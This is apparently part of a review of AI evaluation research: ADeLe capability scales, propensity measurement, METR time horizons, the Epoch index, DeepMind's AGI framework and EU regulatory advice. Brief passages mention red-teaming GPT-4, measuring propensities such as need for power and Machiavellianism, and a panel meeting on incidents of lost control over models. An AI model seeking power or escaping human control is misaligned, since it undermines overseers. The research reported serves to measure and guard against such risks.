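Many benchmarks measured something other than their labels suggest. A set of civil service exam questions that supposedly tests logical reasoning also placed considerable demands on most of the other scales. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish good models from better ones. An assessor given only a question's atypicality, volume and unguessability still reached an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks. Much of what makes success predictable therefore has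 little to do with the capabilities that benchmarks are meant to test.

The *Nature* version uses the scales to explain why some researchers conclude that language models can reason and others that they can't. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was almost perfect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but scored 62% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13% on the hard half. The hard half has many more questions at level 4 on the reasoning scales, which is around the model's ability, and success falls most steeply there. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents this as resolving the debate, since both sides were partly right about different levels of difficulty. It does resolve the conflict between the scores, but it would not persuade someone who doubts that a correct answer shows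 reasoning at all, because the scales measure what a question demands and not how the model arrives at its answer.

Profiles of the models showed that a model's knowledge depended mainly on its size. Reasoning models were stronger in logic and mathematics, as expected, but also in identifying relevant information and in mind modelling. In the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model did little better than the second-largest on almost all scales.

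The newest of the 15 models were o1 and four small DeepSeek models trained to imitate its larger R1, all from around the start of 2025. The *Nature* supplement shows profiles for the same 15, which don't include GPT-5, although Microsoft's article mentions it alongside o1. The published profiles are therefore almost two years behind the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models would also need harder questions, because o1 and other strong models already answered a good share of the level 5 questions correctly. The authors propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for questions that the first one rates 5+.

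### Weak points

One concern is that the method relied on GPT-4o to rate the questions when GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models under test. It was the most predictable of them, as one would expect if it rated questions by how hard it found them. To address this, the researchers repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3 and reported the results in the *Nature* supplement. GPT-4o was still the most predictable, and the average AUROC on new benchmarks hardly changed (0.739 instead of 0.747). With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the rater, the average AUROC fell to 0.714. The method therefore needs a capable rater, which doesn't have to be GPT-4o.

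Two raters can make the same mistake, though. The supplement describes a multiple-choice question about a celebrity who will fuel a rumour by denying it but confirm it by staying silent. The human raters and GPT-4o all rated its mind-modelling demand at level 5, the top of the scale, but GPT-4o then answered it correctly. The authors accept that both ratings may be wrong in such cases.

The mind modelling scale has the weakest evidence. Only about 300 questions were usable for it, and the authors advise caution about the finding that reasoning models are better at mind modelling. The test set also contains few tasks that require a model to act over many steps and adapt to what happens, and none with images or robots. A profile is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform as an agent, which is now a common use.

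Most of the available reviews of ADeLe are by people connected with it. Microsoft and Cambridge Judge Business School both had staff among the co-authors. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by a secondary author who warns that its opinions are "likely somewhat biased". A stronger test would be for an unconnected group to have its own human experts rate new questions, and then check ADeLe's forecasts on current models.

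### Tendencies as well as abilities

A system may fail at something it is able to do because of its tendencies, called propensities. For example, a scheduling program that could find the best assignment of staff to tasks will produce a worse one if it favours workers of one gender. Propensities don't fit the IRT formula, in which a higher value always makes success more likely. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposed a model in which success requires a propensity that is neither too weak nor too strong.

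Their main example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10. On a scale of risk aversion where negative values mean seeking risk, the band for success runs from −3 to 1. The probability of success is

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

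where θ is the system's propensity and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band. The first σ falls towards zero when the propensity is too low, and the second when it is too high. The researchers make the slope a steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability close to one half at the limits, and set A so that it reaches 1 in the middle. With a basic slope of 1, a system at −1 always chooses correctly in this example. The probability is 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2. If the upper limit moves to infinity, the second σ becomes 1 and the formula turns into ordinary two-parameter IRT, so capabilities are a special case.

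Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. They wrote easy multiple-choice questions that a model should get wrong only if it is biased, and had GPT-4.1 rate the band for each. They then used prompts to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other. The method recovered these shifts, and propensities estimated on one benchmark helped predict behaviour on others. Because the researchers induced these tendencies, the results are weaker evidence about the milder ones that models have without such prompts.

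The researchers also took questions from six ADeLe benchmarks and added the estimated propensities to the 18 demand ratings. They report that capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone. How much a propensity helps depends on the test, and a tendency such as extraversion is unlikely to affect answers to most exam questions. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) report that ultracrepidarianism did affect results on benchmarks where half the questions have no answer in the accompanying text, so a model has to refrain from answering them.

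Romero and colleagues' battery, released in October 2026, extends the approach to 28 propensities, including need for power, conscientiousness, altruism and Machiavellianism. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions set in high-risk contexts, such as financial advice and cybersecurity, and recorded the intended band of levels for each. GPT-5.1 then rated each question's band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. One level is a large error here, because each question is supposed to separate two neighbouring levels on a seven-point scale. The researchers used the comparison only to check the questions, not to estimate any system's propensities.

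### A C-test for language models

ADeLe's levels refer to human success rates, which are little help in writing questions that no person can answer. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo returned to the C-test, which sets difficulty by the length and running time of the program that generates a series. The new version replaces the original's tiny machine with a language model, and the programs are prompts in ordinary language. One series begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. The prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" produces the rest.

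The test measures a prompt's length in bits, using the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word). A token with probability P counts as −log₂ P bits, and the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the model then generates is added for running time. For example, a prompt whose three tokens have probabilities of 1/1024, 1/4 and 1/2 has a length of 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 bits. If the model generates 512 tokens to continue the series, that adds 9 bits, for a total of 22. The difficulty of the question is the lowest total for any prompt that works. The model assigns the probabilities with the start of the series as input, so a prompt that the series suggests has few bits. Given 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, the model continues with 11 without a prompt, so the prompt's length is zero.

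A weak model can generate questions for a stronger one in this way, because checking that a rule produces a series is much easier than discovering the rule. A reference model with 14 billion parameters produced questions that the strongest systems couldn't solve. When Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models, their success on a question correlated at −0.79 with its difficulty in bits. The models' abilities on the test correlated at 0.76 with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The test could still supply verified questions across a range of about 190 bits of difficulty above the ability of the strongest model, GPT5Sol.

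These difficulty values use no human results, but they still reflect human culture through the reference model's training text. A different reference model would assign different probabilities and therefore different numbers of bits. The values are also upper limits, because no practical search can rule out a prompt with fewer bits. A question rated as very hard may have a simple rule that the search missed.

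## How far the ideas have spread to laboratories, governments and safety researchers

The group's ideas have reached other organisations in several ways. Former members have taken jobs at Google DeepMind and in government, outside researchers have reused ADeLe's scales, and public bodies have asked members for advice. Two of the best-known measures of AI progress, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, also resemble the group's statistical work, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence because item response theory (IRT) has long been standard in educational testing.

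### Early contacts with governments and companies

Public bodies were consulting Hernández-Orallo before large language models were widely known. His web page lists a presentation at an OECD expert meeting on tests for AI and robotics, and an invitation to a Spanish Senate commission in March 2021. His OECD chapter on identifying AI capabilities was part of a project on the future of skills, which later produced the OECD's AI capability indicators. His advice may have shaped those indicators, but the chapter and the presentation don't show that it did. In 2024 he joined an AI safety consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and he has since reviewed parts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. He has co-organised workshops on AI safety at AI conferences since 2019.

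Hernández-Orallo helped red-team OpenAI's GPT-4, looking for ways to make the model misbehave. In July 2024 he visited Microsoft Research Asia as part of a joint project, and he now has a newer project with the laboratory, called AgentGuard. Microsoft also helped develop ADeLe, so its promotion of the method doesn't count as outside adoption.

### Time horizons and the Epoch index

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on software tasks that took between one second and 30 hours, then ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The formula is

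P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time people take, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter IRT formula with log h as ability and log t as difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the model and not to the instance.

OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models in the study, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. If the slope β were 0.6 for each doubling of task length, o3 would complete 80% of tasks that take people 22 minutes and 23% of those that take 440 minutes. That slope is realistic, since the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

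METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, so adding a new model to the data doesn't change any other model's horizon. ADeLe's demand levels have the same advantage. But METR's difficulty values depend on which people it times. When METR tried the method on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code.

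Kwa and colleagues acknowledge drawing on IRT and cite three works for it, including the group's 2019 article on classifiers. The other two are general guides to IRT, and either could have supplied the mathematics. Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of comparing AI with human working time to a 2023 online post by Richard Ngo, and mention similar ideas in reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. The group's work is therefore an acknowledged precedent for METR's method but not the source of its main idea.

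The time a task takes people can also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their model estimates each task's difficulty from the systems' results as well as from human time. Estimated difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, so progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted held-out results better than METR's, but its difficulty values depend partly on which AI systems are in the data.

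The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is closer to ordinary IRT. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which treats whole benchmarks as if they were single questions:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The researchers fitted all three to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The capabilities also accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons for models.

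Like an IRT ability, a model's place on this scale depends on the other models in the data, and also on how the data are divided into benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count twice. A single number also hides differences between models. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models showed the reverse pattern.

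Ho and colleagues describe question-level data as a promising next step, but they used average scores because results on single questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. Hernández-Orallo's group had criticised this shortage in *Science* two years earlier. The paper by Ho and colleagues cites Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's analysis of benchmark results, but only as one of five earlier attempts to apply IRT to AI. Hernández-Orallo has in turn used Epoch's index to check his new version of the C-test.

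### New uses for ADeLe's method

The clearest case of outsiders reusing the group's work is *Scales++* (2025), by Bean, Seedat and colleagues. They work at Thomson Reuters, the University of Oxford and Imperial College London, and none lists a post in Valencia or at Cambridge. They wanted to save money, because running a model on a large set of benchmarks can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Evaluators therefore want a small set of questions that predicts the full score.

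Earlier methods chose those questions based on previous models' answers. One needed results from 319 models. Another, metabench, used results from more than 5,000. Konstantinos Voudouris, who had worked on measurement layouts with the Cambridge group, co-authored metabench. Neither method can select questions from a new benchmark until many models have been tested on it.

*Scales++* replaces the old results with 16 of ADeLe's scales. GPT-4o rates every question in a benchmark, and an algorithm groups questions with similar ratings. The evaluators run the new model on one question from each group and average its scores, giving more weight to larger groups. They make a second estimate by fitting success curves to the ratings, much as the ADeLe team did, and using the curves to predict how the model would do on the questions it hasn't attempted.

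The final score combines the two estimates. The weight on the first is b²/(b² + v), where b is the estimated bias of the second estimate and v is the variance of the first. If the second estimate is typically 3 points too high and the first has a standard deviation of 4 points, the first gets a weight of 9/(9 + 16), or 36%.

The method used only 0.25% of the questions in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, and predicted full scores with an average error of 3.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it used 2% of the questions and had an average error of 2.9%. Preparation cost less than one-eighteenth as much as for earlier methods.

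These results show that ADeLe's ratings are useful to people who had no part in making them, but not that the ratings measure the right capabilities, because questions can form useful groups even if the scales are mislabelled. Bean and colleagues also relied on the ADeLe team's own validation of GPT-4o as a rater. They used the scales to predict average scores more efficiently, whereas the group developed them because it considered average scores inadequate.

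*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) stays closer to the group's purpose, but it isn't independent, because Hernández-Orallo and Cheke are co-authors. The study follows ADeLe's rating method but uses a new set of 18 capabilities, covering memory, planning and self-control, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. The researchers left out specialist knowledge because they wanted to focus on the basic abilities that employers can take for granted in people but not in machines.

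Prunty and colleagues profiled the capabilities of six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was for their work. A system's suitability score gives more weight to the capabilities that matter most for a task. The systems' abilities varied more between capabilities than between model families, and different kinds of work needed much the same core capabilities.

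Because the two sets of ratings are separate, an employer can update the AI profile when a new model appears without asking the staff again. This is a practical advantage over the group's earlier study of occupations, which measured how much research AI was attracting. But the employees rated how important a capability is, not how much of it the work requires. A task might need only basic memory and yet be impossible without it. The suitability score therefore doesn't show whether a system is good enough, and the researchers recommend using it to choose tasks for a trial, not as a substitute for one.

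### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Ryan Burnell, who led the 2023 *Science* article on reporting results, is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed a way to measure how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by comparing them with people across the range of human cognition. They divide cognition into ten faculties:

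- perception, the processing of sensory information
- generation, the production of text, speech, movements or computer actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning, the drawing of valid conclusions
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition, the ability to interpret social situations and respond appropriately

Problem solving and social cognition each combine several of the other eight.

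The evaluation has three stages. Evaluators first test a system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that no system can have trained on them, and an independent third party audits the tasks and results. Next, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education attempts the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that falls below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world work, even if it is far above the median on the other nine.

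These percentiles compare systems with people directly, which ADeLe's levels do only roughly. But a user who knows that a system outperforms 90% of people at reasoning still doesn't know which reasoning problems it will solve, which an ADeLe ability is meant to indicate. Percentiles also depend on who is in the human sample, and they can't distinguish between two systems that both outperform everyone in it.

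The DeepMind paper cites the group's 2019 article on classifiers as an example of a more sophisticated way to combine task results than averaging, and the group's propensity model as an example of research on what systems tend to do. It also thanks Hernández-Orallo and Cheke for their feedback. But IRT is optional in the framework, and the ten faculties come from decades of research on human cognition by many others. Burnell's move and the acknowledgements are good evidence that the group contributed to the discussion, but not that DeepMind adopted its methods. The framework is still a proposal, since the profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems.

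In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes to obtain the missing tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The group's study of occupations had already pointed to the gaps in metacognition and social interaction.

### Advice to the European Union

Wout Schellaert, who helped develop assessors, now works at the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has required providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect society on a large scale. Schellaert and Hernández-Orallo are co-authors of *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues,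 2026), a *Science* article about how much testing regulators can reasonably demand.

EU law requires official measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues apply these requirements to AI tests. A test is suitable if it gives enough information about a specific risk. It is necessary if no other test gives at least as much information with less cost and intrusion. It is balanced if the burden isn't clearly out of proportion to what the test reveals.

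Their example is a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. A cheap test called HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but a model that passes may still be harmless. Two other tests, BountyBench and CyberGym, are more realistic and more expensive. A regulator could therefore start with the cheap test and require the others only if there are signs of higher risk.

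Like the group's work, the article calls for tests that measure something specific and distinguish between stronger and weaker models. But none of its 14 references is to the group's methods, and it doesn't propose capability profiles or assessors. According to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), the article doesn't represent the AI Office's views or commit the office to anything.

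Members of the group gained a more formal role in June 2026, when the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises the AI Office on evaluation methods and can alert it to systemic risks. The Commission's list of members includes Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, who is now an assistant research professor at the Leverhulme Centre, according to the University of Cambridge. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is from the same centre and co-wrote the group's 2021 paper on generality.

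Hernández-Orallo said he would try to "bring scientific rigour to the assessment of AI capabilities and tendencies" in *European AI Law* (2026), an announcement by his university, UPV in Valencia. He also wants the panel to do more to anticipate the risks of future systems. Other members, such as Hjalmar Wijk, a co-author of METR's paper on time horizons, have their own methods to recommend. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of models, and about AI that improves itself. ADeLe's published test set has few tasks for agents, so it is of limited help with such risks.

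Marko Tešić, the second author of the workplace study, now works at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The AI Security Institute is part of that department, but his job is not evidence that the institute uses the group's methods.

### Teaching and the newsletter

Hernández-Orallo also promotes the group's approach through teaching. He runs the International Programme on AI Evaluation, which covers capabilities and safety. UPV also calls him the driving force behind the AI evaluation programme at ValgrAI, a Valencian graduate school. He founded a newsletter on AI evaluation, whose *AI Evaluation Digest* covers new work from across the field.

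*Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, a 2025 conference paper from the group, classifies the field's main schools by their goals, methods and culture. This helps readers avoid false comparisons. For example, METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while DeepMind proposes to measure how many people a system outperforms, and neither result can be converted into the other. The group has also published PREP-Eval, a protocol for registering the plan of an evaluation before running it.

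Influence through teaching is hard to trace, because an evaluator who learned from the programme to publish results for every question has no particular reason to cite the group.
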